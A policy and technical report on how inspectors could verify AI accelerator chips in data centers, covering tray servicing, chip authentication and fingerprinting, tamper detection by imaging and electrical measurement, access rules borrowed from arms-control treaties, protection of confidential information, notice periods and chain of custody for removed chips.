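NVIDIA allows only "technically qualified persons" to service the GB200 rack, and its service manual lists only three kinds of parts for customers to replace themselves: power supplies, their management modules and cache drives. Lenovo reserves work on compute trays for trained technicians. For its B200 server, Lenovo's *Front B200 GPU cold plate module replacement (trained technician only)* requires technicians certified by Lenovo's service organisation.

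According to Lenovo, one technician with a suitable lift can handle a GB300 tray. Work on a coolant loop may take more people. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem SR780a V3 GPU Water Loop Service Guide* specifies two people and a device that can lift 181 kilograms, although it covers a much heavier kind of server.

Inspectors could get the same training, but they would need it for every rack design they might encounter, and the operator could blame them for any later fault. They will probably watch the operator's technicians do the work instead, which keeps responsibility for damage clear and avoids giving outsiders access to live equipment. Operators may often have nobody qualified to lift a cold plate, in which case a technician from the vendor could do it.

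The technicians who handle the evidence are employed by the company under inspection, so one could swap a small module while moving the tray to a workbench, or damage a part and call it an accident. Inspectors should agree on the order of steps beforehand and keep the tray in sight from the moment it leaves the rack. Two inspectors per crew would be sensible, one to take photographs and notes and one to watch the technician's hands.

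## Checking a chip on site without destroying it

Inspectors can find out within minutes whether a powered-on tray holds real, working accelerators of the declared model. Checking them for alterations takes longer and gives a much less certain answer. Researchers have detected altered circuit boards with almost no errors, but they used hobby boards and PC parts, a few at a time. No published experiment appears to have looked for alterations to a data-center accelerator.

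### Serial numbers and cryptographic identities

Reading a serial number from a label takes seconds, but anyone can copy or move a label. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026) that the defendants in the Super Micro case staged thousands of replica servers for an audit by the manufacturer, then reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial number stickers. That defendant has since pleaded guilty, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

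Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and to examine the stickers for signs of tampering. A stronger check is attestation, which authenticates the running chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses a private key to sign that number along with measurements of its firmware and configuration. The inspector's computer checks the signature against certificates that lead back to NVIDIA and compares the measurements with reference values. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks these signed measurements from NVIDIA's H100 and B200, though the reference values presumably still come from NVIDIA.

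Attestation exposes replicas, wrong models and unapproved firmware, but it can't establish whether someone has altered the chip. If an alteration affects the part that takes the measurements, the chip may still sign the expected values. An extra component on the board may leave the firmware and configuration unchanged, so the report would still match. Tee and Happel (2026) also warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access and laboratory equipment could extract the chip's signing key, which would let a different device impersonate the chip.

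Baker and colleagues trace the problem to using the same chip to run the work and to verify it. Better security might require delaying or replacing the whole chip, which goes against the maker's commercial interests. In some parts of NVIDIA's rack-scale systems, the key sits in a separate security chip, so a valid signature is weaker evidence about the component next to it.

### Identities from manufacturing variation

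No two chips are manufactured exactly alike. A physical unclonable function (PUF) uses these tiny differences to identify a chip, so there is no stored key to steal. *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen, 2015) found usable PUFs in Nvidia GPUs. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) identified computers by small speed differences between the execution units of their GPUs.

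Tee and Happel tested a version of this idea on the H200, a data-center accelerator. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. The verifier supplies a random seed that changes the race, so an operator can't reuse an old answer. The experiment covered 24 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs for each seed. A single run took about 2.9 seconds and matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better of two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

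This is promising for a check that needs no special equipment, but 24 GPUs make only 276 pairs, too few to show how often two chips among 100,000 would look alike. An inspector's task would be easier in one respect, because the inspector could use the declared serial number to compare the chip with one record instead of 24. But somebody has to create that record before the chip is sold, and Tee and Happel have not established that the fingerprint stays the same after transport, a power cycle or a change of temperature. For chips already in use, inspectors could record the fingerprint on their first visit and check on the next visit that the same chip is still there.

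An inspector can identify a chip's model without a record of that individual chip. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measure how long each processing unit takes to reach different regions of memory. An old V100 behaves as a single unit, an H200 as two halves, and a B200 as two dies with a delay of 30 clock cycles between them. The full measurement takes about 2.5 seconds and would expose an older chip labelled as a newer one. Alpay and Alpay also tried to recognise individual chips and made no errors, but they compared only two, which were different products.

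Both methods identify a chip but do not test it for alterations. If an owner adds a component to the board, the GPU's fingerprint will probably stay the same. The tests also run as software on the operator's machine, which could return false timings. Inspectors could reduce that risk by booting the tray from their own drive.

### Photographs, magnification and X-rays

Once the tray is out and its cover is off, inspectors can photograph the boards under fixed lighting and compare the photos with those of a genuine tray. *FPIC* (2022) describes the usual method, in which software aligns the two images and marks the differences. This should reveal parts that someone has added, removed or replaced, provided they are in view. *PCB Component Detection using Computer Vision for Hardware Assurance* (2022) found that machine learning had made little progress on circuit boards. Image recognition has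 improved a lot since, but nobody seems to have published an error rate for accelerator boards.

Photographs can show some differences between pieces of hardware but not others. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *PDNPulse*, bought three imitation Intel network adapters, which lacked the embossed lettering on one component and had a cheaper circuit in one corner. Carefully comparing photographs would reveal both differences. But they also found two batches of a cloned hobby board that looked identical and differed electrically.

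Inspectors can use magnification to look for scratches and reprinted markings on the packages, and for solder joints that differ from the factory's. To inspect the GPU itself, technicians have to remove the cold plate first. Even then, most of the solder joints are under the package, and an inspector looking from the side sees only the outer rows. Traces of heat or fresh solder may also come from a legitimate repair.

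X-rays pass through the package and the board, so they can show hidden joints, copper wiring in the inner layers, and components underneath others. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) calls X-ray imaging a powerful tool for finding security problems in circuit boards. A flat image takes minutes, but everything in it overlaps, which is a serious drawback for a GPU package with stacked memory and thousands of joints. Computed tomography separates the layers by combining images from many angles, but it could take hours for a large board. *From Talent Shortage to Workforce Excellence in the CHIPS Act Era* (2023) describes this kind of board examination as still manual and heavily dependent on experts. Ordinary X-ray machines can't show individual transistors, so they miss changes to the silicon itself.

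### Electrical fingerprints

Every component on a board connects, directly or indirectly, to the wiring that supplies power. Adding or replacing a part changes that wiring's impedance, its opposition to alternating current, at some frequencies. Zhu and colleagues measured the impedance with the boards switched off. They touched probes to several points on the power wiring, swept a signal from 300 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz, and compared the resulting curves with those of genuine boards. The measurements require probes that cost about $20 each and a laboratory instrument called a vector network analyser.

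Their experiments, on 76 boards in total, are among the best published evidence on detecting alterations:

| Board | Sample | Difference to detect | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom microprocessor board | 4, with additions switched on and off | Added chip or resistor | None |
| Arduino Due hobby board | 5 genuine, 5 altered | Three added circuits | None |
| PYNQ-Z1 development board | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | None |
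| PYNQ-Z2 development board | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | False alarms and misses |
| PC motherboard | 4 and 3 from two production lines | One different transistor | None |
| Intel network adapter | 3 genuine, 3 imitation | Cheaper parts | None |
| Arduino Uno hobby board | 13 official, 26 from other makers | Different parts in the same layout | None |

In most rows, "none" means that the genuine and altered boards formed two groups that did not overlap. This is weaker evidence than choosing a cut-off in advance and then testing it on new boards. The samples are also small, so the true false-alarm rate is uncertain. If five genuine boards raise no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 13 boards, it could be as high as 21%.

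GPU boards will probably be harder to check than these. Capacitors on the power wiring partly hide other components, and a board that feeds 1,400 watts to each GPU needs many capacitors. In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues, doubling the number of capacitors made detection less accurate. More probe points improve accuracy. On the Arduino Due, a single point gave between 62% and 91% accuracy depending on its position, while four points gave 100%. But five points require 15 measurements, and inspectors would need the vendor's help to find suitable places on a GPU board. The metal cold plate may also affect the readings, so the reference boards would need the same plate.

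Zhu and colleagues did not try to detect changes inside a chip, though such changes could also affect impedance. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) cites work that used impedance measurements to detect that someone had polished a chip's package. It also cites a demonstration in which radio waves were used to detect tampering inside a running server. The radio method needs a baseline from the same closed box, so it suits monitoring between visits better than a first inspection.

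*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) describes the experiment on hardware most like a modern GPU package. It used a programmable AMD chip with three linked pieces of silicon and stacked memory in one package. Circuits on one piece disturbed the shared power supply and measured the response. These measurements could reveal a small malicious circuit on the neighbouring piece, even when that circuit was inactive, and an increase from 129 to 133 connections between the pieces.

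This shows that an alteration inside a package can leave an electrical trace, but Monfared and colleagues used one development kit and emulated the alterations by reprogramming it. They did not have to distinguish an alteration from the normal differences between two genuine units, which is the harder problem for an inspector. The method also needs sensor circuits inside the package. A vendor might be able to design them into a future accelerator, but the inspector would then again be relying on the chip's own measurements of itself.

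### What counts as genuine

Photographs, X-rays and electrical measurements all need more than one trusted reference sample, sometimes called a golden sample. The errors on the PYNQ-Z2 arose because one of the genuine boards had a main chip made 12 weeks earlier than the chips on the other two. That board differed from the other two more than one of the boards with a recycled chip did. The motherboard result has a similar problem. Both production lines were legitimate, and Zhu and colleagues treated one as counterfeit only for the experiment, so the same detection would have been a false alarm in a real inspection.

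Inspectors therefore need references for each board revision and production batch at the site, and the register should record each chip's revision and batch. A few references per batch may be enough. With the Arduino Uno, four examples of each version were enough to classify the others without error. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* includes federal guidance that lists a change of specifications or factory location as a sign that hardware may need inspection. Inspectors are also least likely to have a suitable reference after such a change.

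Inspectors do not have to use the vendor's own samples as references. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) simulates the electrical signature of a genuine board from its design files, so inspectors would need trusted design files but no physical sample. They could also compare randomly chosen trays from several sites. An altered tray should stand out if most of the others are genuine, but the comparison would not reveal a change that the factory made to every board.

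Repairs can make a genuine chip look altered. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repairs faulty memory by permanently switching off part of it. The GPU still works, but its measurements change, and with certain driver versions it fails attestation. NVIDIA says this is not a security vulnerability, but an inspector without the repair history could mistake the failure for tampering.

Electrical tests, by contrast, may not detect that a chip was removed and put back. Zhu and colleagues removed the main chips from all five PYNQ-Z1 boards and soldered them back on. The readings shifted by 2.7 to 11.4, well below the alarm threshold of about 100. An honest repair would therefore raise no alarm, but neither would removing a chip for some other purpose and returning it. Inspectors would have to check the solder for signs of removal and compare what they found with the repair log.

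If a test wrongly flags 1% of genuine trays, inspectors who examine 230 trays at a site with no altered chips have a 90% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 10% requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,200. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would require testing about 6,500 genuine trays without a false alarm. Inspectors can use a less accurate test if they follow up each alarm with a different check instead of treating it as proof of a violation.

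### Beside the rack or in a separate room

The timing tests have published durations. The other times below are rough estimates, since nobody seems to have timed these checks on an accelerator tray. The estimates exclude the time needed to remove and refit cold plates.

| Check | Equipment | Time | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Eyes or a scanner | Seconds per chip | At the rack |
| Cryptographic identity | Inspector's computer | Under a minute per chip | In the rack, powered |
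| Timing fingerprint | Software | 3 to 6 seconds per chip | In the rack, powered |
| Photographs | Camera, stand and lights | 10 to 20 minutes per tray | Bench near the rack |
| Magnification | Microscope | 10 to 15 minutes per package | Room on site |
| Impedance | Network analyser and probes | 15 to 30 minutes per board | Room on site |
| Flat X-ray images | Shielded X-ray cabinet | 15 to 30 minutes per board | Room on site |
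| X-ray tomography | Larger X-ray machine | Hours per board | Room on site or laboratory |

The powered checks are best done in the rack because the tray needs the rack's coolant and electricity to run. Inspectors could take photographs in the aisle, but to use a microscope or fine probes they need a steady table, protection against static electricity, and less noise. The X-ray cabinet is heavy and must meet radiation rules, so a large site would do better to keep one permanently than to bring one in for each visit.

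Authenticating and photographing a tray adds little to the time needed to pull it, so it makes sense to do both for every tray in the sample. But at 30 minutes for each of a tray's two boards, X-raying 230 trays would occupy one machine around the clock for nearly ten days. X-raying only a random quarter of them would lower the chance of finding an alteration that is visible only by X-ray from 90% to at most 44%. A site that has to rule out such alterations with 90% confidence would need four or five machines to finish in about two days.

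## Admitting and escorting inspectors, and protecting confidential information

Data centers admit outsiders every day, but their usual rules would forbid most of the steps in examining an opened tray. Arms inspectors have worked under different rules for decades, and many of those rules would suit AI chip inspections with some changes. The hardest problem is how much notice to give, because an operator wants warning so that it can protect its secrets but could use the same warning to hide tampering.

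### How outsiders get in today

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets an outsider into a data center only if an approved employee requests it, according to its *Data Center Controls*. The employee has to give a business reason, specify which part of the building the visitor needs and set an end date. The visitor then shows identification, signs in and stays with an escort. Microsoft also assigns an escort, who watches the visitor on camera together with a control room supervisor. If a visitor takes the badge home, it stops working within 24 hours.

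Equinix rents space in its buildings to many companies, an arrangement called colocation. It checks each visitor's identification against a list and takes a biometric scan of first-time contacts. According to Equinix's *Entering and Exiting an IBX*, visitors cannot bring in weapons, magnets or electromagnetic devices, and may have to pass through a metal detector.

Operators also restrict what visitors can record or carry. Equinix forbids photography and video to keep its customers anonymous. Microsoft also forbids photographs, restricts personal laptops and phones, and requires management approval for maintenance equipment. The *Data Center Visitor Terms & Conditions* of Centrilogic, a hosting company, require visitors to agree to searches and to get written permission to bring in or remove equipment. An inspection team with a camera, a network analyser and its own boot drive would need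 exemptions from most of these rules.

Most data center owners and operators regard unauthorized activity inside the building as the greatest physical threat to their computers, according to the Uptime Institute (2023), which advises the industry. AWS refuses tours even to its own customers because each site serves many customers. Microsoft offers a virtual tour instead, citing "prohibitive security, safety, and staffing issues".

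Auditors are the closest thing to inspectors that data centers regularly admit. External auditors check AWS against more than 2,600 requirements over the year, according to AWS's *Data Layer*. They may interview staff about how they dispose of storage drives, watch security footage, observe entrances and hallways, and test electronic locks. AWS does not mention anyone opening a server, so inspections of the computers themselves would be unfamiliar to operators.

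At a rented site, inspectors also need more than one party's consent. EdgeCore, a data center landlord, lets each customer decide who may enter that customer's space, but checks visitors' identification and can insist that its own staff accompany them. An inspector there would need the operator to authorize the visit and EdgeCore to admit them. The operator's own customers don't control entry, but their contracts may promise that no outsider will touch the machines that hold their data.

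Negotiating consent on the day of a visit would be slow, so operators could put consent to inspection into their leases and cloud contracts in advance. The law also has to specify who gets notice of an inspection. For international nuclear inspections in the United States, the US Code requires written notice to "the owner, operator, occupant, or agent in charge". Notifying one of them is enough, so a landlord could know about an inspection before the company whose racks are being inspected. A law on chip inspections should require notice to both the building owner and the operator, and leave the operator to tell its tenants.

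### Access rules in three arms control regimes

The IAEA relies on two layers of agreements (model texts reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Under the basic safeguards agreement, inspectors routinely check declared nuclear material, and they can make some of these visits at random and without notice. The Additional Protocol extends their access to other places, such as other buildings on a nuclear site. For this access, they normally have to give at least 24 hours' written notice that states their reasons. If they are already inspecting a site, they can visit another part of it on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

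New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage sites, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The earlier START I treaty allowed 28 inspections of four types, but a single New START visit could cover what had previously taken two.

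A New START inspection team of up to ten people gave at least 32 hours' notice before landing and named the base it wanted to inspect only after arriving. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts opened its front end. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

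The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the host at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border, then up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. Access is quicker at most facilities the host has already declared, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and the briefing before entry can last at most three hours.

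Once inside, the team works under managed access, in which the two sides negotiate what inspectors see. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to checking whether particular substances are present. It can also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings instead of entering them all. Because a cover could hide a violation as easily as a trade secret, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from a doorway.

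| Regime | Notice | Limit on visits | Host's say over inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, routine inspections | Sometimes none | Set by the amount of material | Must accept each one |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or 2 on a site already under inspection | None fixed | Three months to reject one |
| New START | 32 hours before landing, base named later | 18 a year | Could object to names on a list |
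| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours | None fixed | 30 days to reject one, but not after notice of a visit |

### Which rules would work for AI chips

The IAEA's routine inspections are a better model for sampling chips than the Additional Protocol. The protocol bars inspectors from verifying a country's declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and drawing 230 trays at random from a register is systematic. Routine inspections combine random selection with occasional unannounced visits, though the IAEA can tell the host roughly which periods of the year to expect these visits.

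An annual limit on visits would reassure operators, but once inspectors have reached it, operators don't have to worry about another visit until the new year. Inspectors would do better to save some visits for the last weeks of the year.

Inspections would be very slow under New START's team size and the Additional Protocol's working hours. A New START-sized team of ten people makes five crews of two, and the Additional Protocol allows access only during regular working hours unless the host agrees otherwise. At two hours a tray and eight hours a day, five crews would need almost 12 working days to inspect a sample of 230 trays, and nobody could move hardware around the site in the meantime. Keeping ten crews at work around the clock would take at least 40 inspectors on 12-hour shifts.

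The operator also has to supply escorts. Neither the IAEA texts nor the chemical convention specifies how many, but both require that escorts not delay the inspectors. The same rule should apply in data centers, because an operator that insisted on one escort per visitor could slow an inspection by being short of staff. One escort per crew, in addition to the technician who handles the tray, seems enough.

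Both regimes also forbid inspectors to operate the facility, so inspectors must ask the host's staff to do anything they want done. This suits liquid-cooled racks well, since the operator's technicians will probably do the physical work anyway.

Rules on inspectors' nationality are harder to apply to AI chips. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, a country has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector and can object to an accepted one later, but it can't remove anyone from a team after receiving notice of that team's visit. If rejections leave too few inspectors, the convention's executive council takes up the matter. An AI agreement would need both the limit on removals and the council review. Few people can tell a genuine accelerator board from an altered one, and many of them presumably work in the United States, China or Taiwan, so a few rejections could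 leave hardly any qualified inspectors.

Challenge inspections go further and exclude nationals of both the country that requests the inspection and the country that receives it. At some data centers, this would leave nobody who could enter. For example, AWS restricts its GovCloud sites, which serve US government work, to employees it has validated as US citizens, but a challenge inspection in the United States would exclude US citizens from the team.

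Arms-control lists of approved equipment should transfer well to chip inspections, but they will need more detail. The US State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, an annex to START I, allowed each American team five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones. Unlike a tape measure, a network analyser or a digital X-ray machine contains a computer that can store and transmit data, so a list for chip inspections would have to specify each device's model, software and storage.

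Rules for watching the exits need to be stricter than in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which exempts people on foot and personal cars from inspection as they leave. A compute tray fits in the back of a car and a management controller would fit in a pocket, so an exemption that makes sense for drums of chemicals doesn't suit data centers. Data centers can already screen people with metal detectors, so inspectors could ask the operator to screen everyone who leaves during a visit.

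### What an inspector could learn

An inspector in a data hall might learn several kinds of secrets, which need different protection:

| Secret | What gives it away | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants' identities | Labels, screens, staff conversations | Move workloads, cover neighbouring racks, identify trays only by serial number |
| Cluster size and network layout | Racks, cable routes, site map | Cover switches and cables, show map entries only for selected trays |
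| Vendor's designs | Photographs, X-rays, reference drawings | Keep images on site, report only matches and differences |
| Tenants' models and data | Memory, drives, logs | Stop the job, overwrite memory, remove drives |
| Site security | Doors, cameras, guards' routines | Fixed route, no description in the report |

Cluster size is the hardest confidential detail to hide from inspectors, because enforcing a limit on the number of chips requires counting them. But the number is often less secret than operators suggest. Epoch AI, for example, has published an estimate for Colossus 2. The network layout is more sensitive because it may reveal how a company trains its models, but inspectors rarely need to see all of it.

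The site map poses a similar problem. Inspectors need the operator to commit to the position of every chip, but the complete map would show them the whole cluster. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a solution for records of computing work. The operator keeps the records and gives the inspectors only a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a record, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the record.

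The same method could protect the map. Each day, the operator would hash each tray's entry separately, adding a secret random number so that nobody could guess the contents, and send the hashes to the inspectors. After the draw, it would reveal the entries for the selected trays. The inspectors could confirm that the operator had not changed those entries, but would learn almost nothing about the rest of the site beyond the number of trays.

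### What switching off a tray erases

Cutting the power erases an accelerator's working memory and the main memory of the tray's processors, but not always immediately. Researchers have chilled the memory of ordinary computers, switched the computers off, and recovered encryption keys minutes later. The operator can remove this risk by overwriting the memory before cutting the power. A GB300 accelerator has up to 288 gigabytes of memory and can write about 8 terabytes a second, so overwriting its memory takes well under a second in principle.

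This step is worth doing every time because a single tray could hold a complete copy of a valuable model. The tray's four accelerators together have more than a terabyte of memory, enough to store a trillion parameters at one byte each.

Other parts of the tray keep their contents without power:

- the boot and cache drives, which may hold a tenant's data or pieces of a model
- the chips that store firmware
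- the management controllers' settings and logs, which may show network addresses and when jobs ran
- the keys in the security chip
- the accelerator's own record of its serial number and past faults.

Removing the drives protects most of the tenant's data. If a tray later leaves the site, AWS's rules would require the drives to stay behind anyway, because AWS keeps control of storage that held customer data until the storage has been securely decommissioned. But the firmware and keys may be part of the safeguard that inspectors came to check, and an operator that erased them to protect confidential information could also erase signs of tampering.

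The two sides should therefore agree in advance on what the operator may clear. This would include memory and drives but not firmware or keys. For logs, the operator could keep a full copy and show inspectors only the entries about firmware changes and repairs. Inspectors also need to authenticate the accelerators before anyone clears the tray.

### Cameras, instruments and the report

Inspectors and data center operators each have reason to distrust the other's camera, because an inspector's camera might contain a hidden transmitter and an operator's might alter the pictures. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, escorts from the host country took photographs at the inspectors' request with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.

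The operator could photograph the AI chips while inspectors direct the shots, and the inspectors would not need to take copies of the images off site. An offline computer at the data center could compare each image with the vendor's reference image and show only whether the two match. The reference images could stay on that computer, so neither the inspectors nor the operator would get a complete set of board drawings.

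Someone still has to check the camera and the computer. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspecting organization keeps and calibrates its own equipment, and the host can examine it at the border and refuse anything that doesn't match the approved description. This examination may miss a well-hidden transmitter. A stronger method is for inspectors to bring several identical instruments and let the operator choose some at random to take apart. The inspectors use the others and leave them at the site afterwards, so no stored data leaves with the inspectors. Cankaya wants confidential data to stay in the facility even if it is encrypted.

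An inspection report can also reveal confidential information. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars challenge inspectors from documenting information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation and from keeping irrelevant material. A report on a routine data center inspection could give only the number of trays examined, the checks performed and the number of unexplained differences. This would be enough for a government to judge compliance without revealing the data center's tenants or layout.

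A difference would be harder to report so briefly, because the inspecting government will want to see the evidence before accusing anyone. Cankaya suggests agreeing beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, to establish whether the cause was a technical error or deliberate cheating. Without such a procedure, an operator could use confidentiality to block the investigation once inspectors had found a difference.

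### Spying, sabotage and the UNSCOM case

Operators have good reason to fear that inspectors might spy, because inspectors have done so before. The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and supplied much of its intelligence. One of its many successes came in 1995, when Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons after UNSCOM had traced large imports of material for growing bacteria.

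Iraq also hid documents and equipment from the inspectors, and UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi radio traffic to learn how. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's network of monitoring cameras and used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. For years, Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and it had expelled the Americans among them in 1997.

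The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British forces bombed Iraq, and UNSCOM never returned. Iraq had already stopped cooperating by then, so the spying can't be the only reason inspections ended. But the reports of spying made it much harder to defend UNSCOM as neutral, and no inspectors looked for the weapons UNSCOM had covered until November 2002. By then the UN had replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments.

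UNSCOM's experience is a better argument for strict rules for inspectors than for keeping them out. The listening equipment worked because it was part of a permanent system that transmitted pictures. Inspectors who photograph boards during a visit don't need to transmit anything, and the operator can check that their instruments contain no radio. An inspecting body can also employ its own staff and accept intelligence from governments without passing anything back.

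Cankaya suggests that the inspected side could require inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another. An inspector who wanted to plant a device would then have to do it in front of colleagues as well as escorts.

Sabotage is also difficult if inspectors never touch the hardware. The greatest danger is probably the boot drive, because the operator would be running the inspectors' software on its own machine. The operator could examine a copy of the software first and keep the tray disconnected from every network, including the copper links to the rest of the rack, while the software runs. If the operator still distrusted a tray afterwards, it could keep that tray out of sensitive jobs, which would affect only a small part of a large site.

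Nuclear arms control is a partial precedent for admitting inspectors to data centers. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that states accepted having inspectors physically close to sensitive things. But data centers need stronger protection against copying than missile bases do, because a complete AI model can fit on a pocket-sized drive. They already need this protection against their own contractors, since vendors' technicians handle the same machines.

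### Military tenants and export rules

Some tenants will be armies or intelligence agencies. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that such institutions will use AI for secret purposes and that a future treaty may have to cover those uses. Governments have usually protected this kind of work by exempting it from inspection. When the United States accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, it kept the right to exclude anything of direct national security significance and to decide alone what qualifies, according to the US government's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002).

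The exemption did little harm to nuclear inspections in the United States, which is allowed to have nuclear weapons anyway, but a similar one would do much more harm to an agreement on AI. If a country could exempt 10% of a site's chips and put all the altered ones among them, inspectors would find none of the altered chips by randomly sampling the rest, however many they checked. An AI agreement would at least need to limit the number of exempt chips and require inspectors to count them.

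Managed access may work better than an exemption at sites with both secret and ordinary tenants. The US government planned to use it at installations that housed both civil nuclear work and national security work. In a data center, secret tenants could have their own hall. Staff with security clearances could clear the selected trays, remove their drives and carry the trays to a room outside the hall, so that inspectors could examine them without entering it. The inspectors could not watch the trays leave the rack, so they would be less sure that these were the right ones. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, which is easier to arrange before construction.

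Export law can restrict inspections even at an ordinary site. The United States treats revealing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even on American soil, and letting a foreigner inspect equipment can count if the inspection reveals the technology. A glance at a closed rack probably reveals too little to matter, but reference drawings and X-ray images of a board might reveal enough to require a license, and an operator is unlikely to rely on its own judgement that they don't. American export rules already contain an exception for international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI agreement would need a similar exception, because export law could otherwise conflict with the right to inspect chips.

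### How much notice to give

If an operator has altered 1% of the chips at a site with 100,000, they fill at least 250 trays. Suppose that a crew can replace an altered tray with a clean one in an hour. The notice period then determines how many crews the operator needs to replace them all before inspectors arrive:

| Time available | Example | Crews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | IAEA, second location on the same site | 125 |
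| 24 hours | IAEA Additional Protocol | 11 |
| 39 hours | Chemical challenge inspection, most declared sites | 7 |
| 120 hours | Chemical challenge inspection, slowest case | 3 |

A large site could easily find 11 crews. It might also have enough clean trays, since Lenovo's recommended stock of spares comes to 500 for a site this size. But two hours would be much too short to replace all the altered trays. Replacing only some would help the operator, but if it replaced half, a sample of 230 would still have a 68% chance of including at least one of the rest. It would have to replace nine-tenths to bring that chance down to about 21%.

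Daily hashes of the site map would make it much riskier for an operator to replace hardware at the last minute. The inspectors would already hold a commitment to the old positions, so the operator would have to explain any selected tray with new serial numbers. The hashes don't help against altered firmware, and even two hours' notice is too long to guard against it unless the chips have already reported their firmware versions.

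Inspectors can also make cheating harder to hide by naming the site only after they arrive in the country, as New START teams did. A company with altered chips at several sites would then have to remove the evidence from all of them every time inspectors arrived, interrupting whatever those chips were doing.

Operators need less warning to protect their secrets than they may claim. At Meta's pace, a large training job could reach its next checkpoint, stop and restart without the selected trays within about 45 minutes. Overwriting memory takes seconds, and removing a few drives or covering the neighbouring racks takes minutes. The operator can do all of this after the random draw, and only for the selected trays, while inspectors watch from too far away to read the screens.

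At most sites, inspectors could arrive with two hours' notice or none, freeze hardware and firmware changes, draw the sample, and authenticate the selected chips before letting the operator clear the trays holding them. Tenants whose work is too secret for this need a separate hall from the start, because moving them out before each visit could take days, which would give the operator time to replace any altered trays.

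## Custody and laboratory examination of removed chips

Laboratories can open an accelerator, strip it layer by layer and photograph its circuits, but they can compare only a small part of a current chip with its design in a reasonable time. Even a clear finding will be weak evidence if the operator can plausibly say that the chip examined never came from its rack. Inspectors therefore need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the chip, where and under what seal.

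### From the rack to the laboratory

Suppose inspectors have authenticated an accelerator while it was running, watched technicians pull its tray and finished their checks on site. They now want a laboratory to open the chip. At each stage, someone could swap it or dispute what happened to it:

| Stage | Possible swap or dispute | Record that guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | A different tray reaches the bench | Cryptographic identity read before power-off, serial numbers, continuous video |
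| Clearing of data | The operator erases evidence, or later accuses the laboratory of copying data | Signed list of what the operator cleared and which drives it kept |
| Packing | Someone substitutes another board | Close-up photographs, weight, numbers of both sides' seals |
| Transport | Someone opens the box on the way | Unbroken seals, a signature and time at every change of carrier |
| Receipt | Each side blames the other for damage | Joint check of seals and photographs before anyone opens the box |
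| Storage | Laboratory staff reach the chip unobserved | Two locks with separate keyholders, a log of every entry |
| Examination | The laboratory damages the chip and reports tampering | Images before and after every irreversible step |
| Disposal | A working chip or its design leaks out | Witnessed destruction, closed entry in the chip register |

Inspectors should send the whole tray if the laboratory can supply the power and coolant to run it. The laboratory can then repeat the cryptographic query on arrival and compare the response with the one recorded at the rack, which would expose most swaps even if someone had defeated the seals. Before powering on the tray, the laboratory should copy the firmware with a separate reader, in case altered firmware erases itself at startup. But sending the whole tray means the operator loses the use of four accelerators instead of the two on the selected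 board.

Once the laboratory has confirmed the chip's identity, the vendor should revoke the certificate for its signing key, in case someone extracts the key during the examination.

The inspectors and the operator should both seal the box that carries the removed chips to the laboratory. If only the inspectors sealed it, the operator could accuse them of opening it on the way and planting evidence. With two seals, neither side can open the box without the other finding out.

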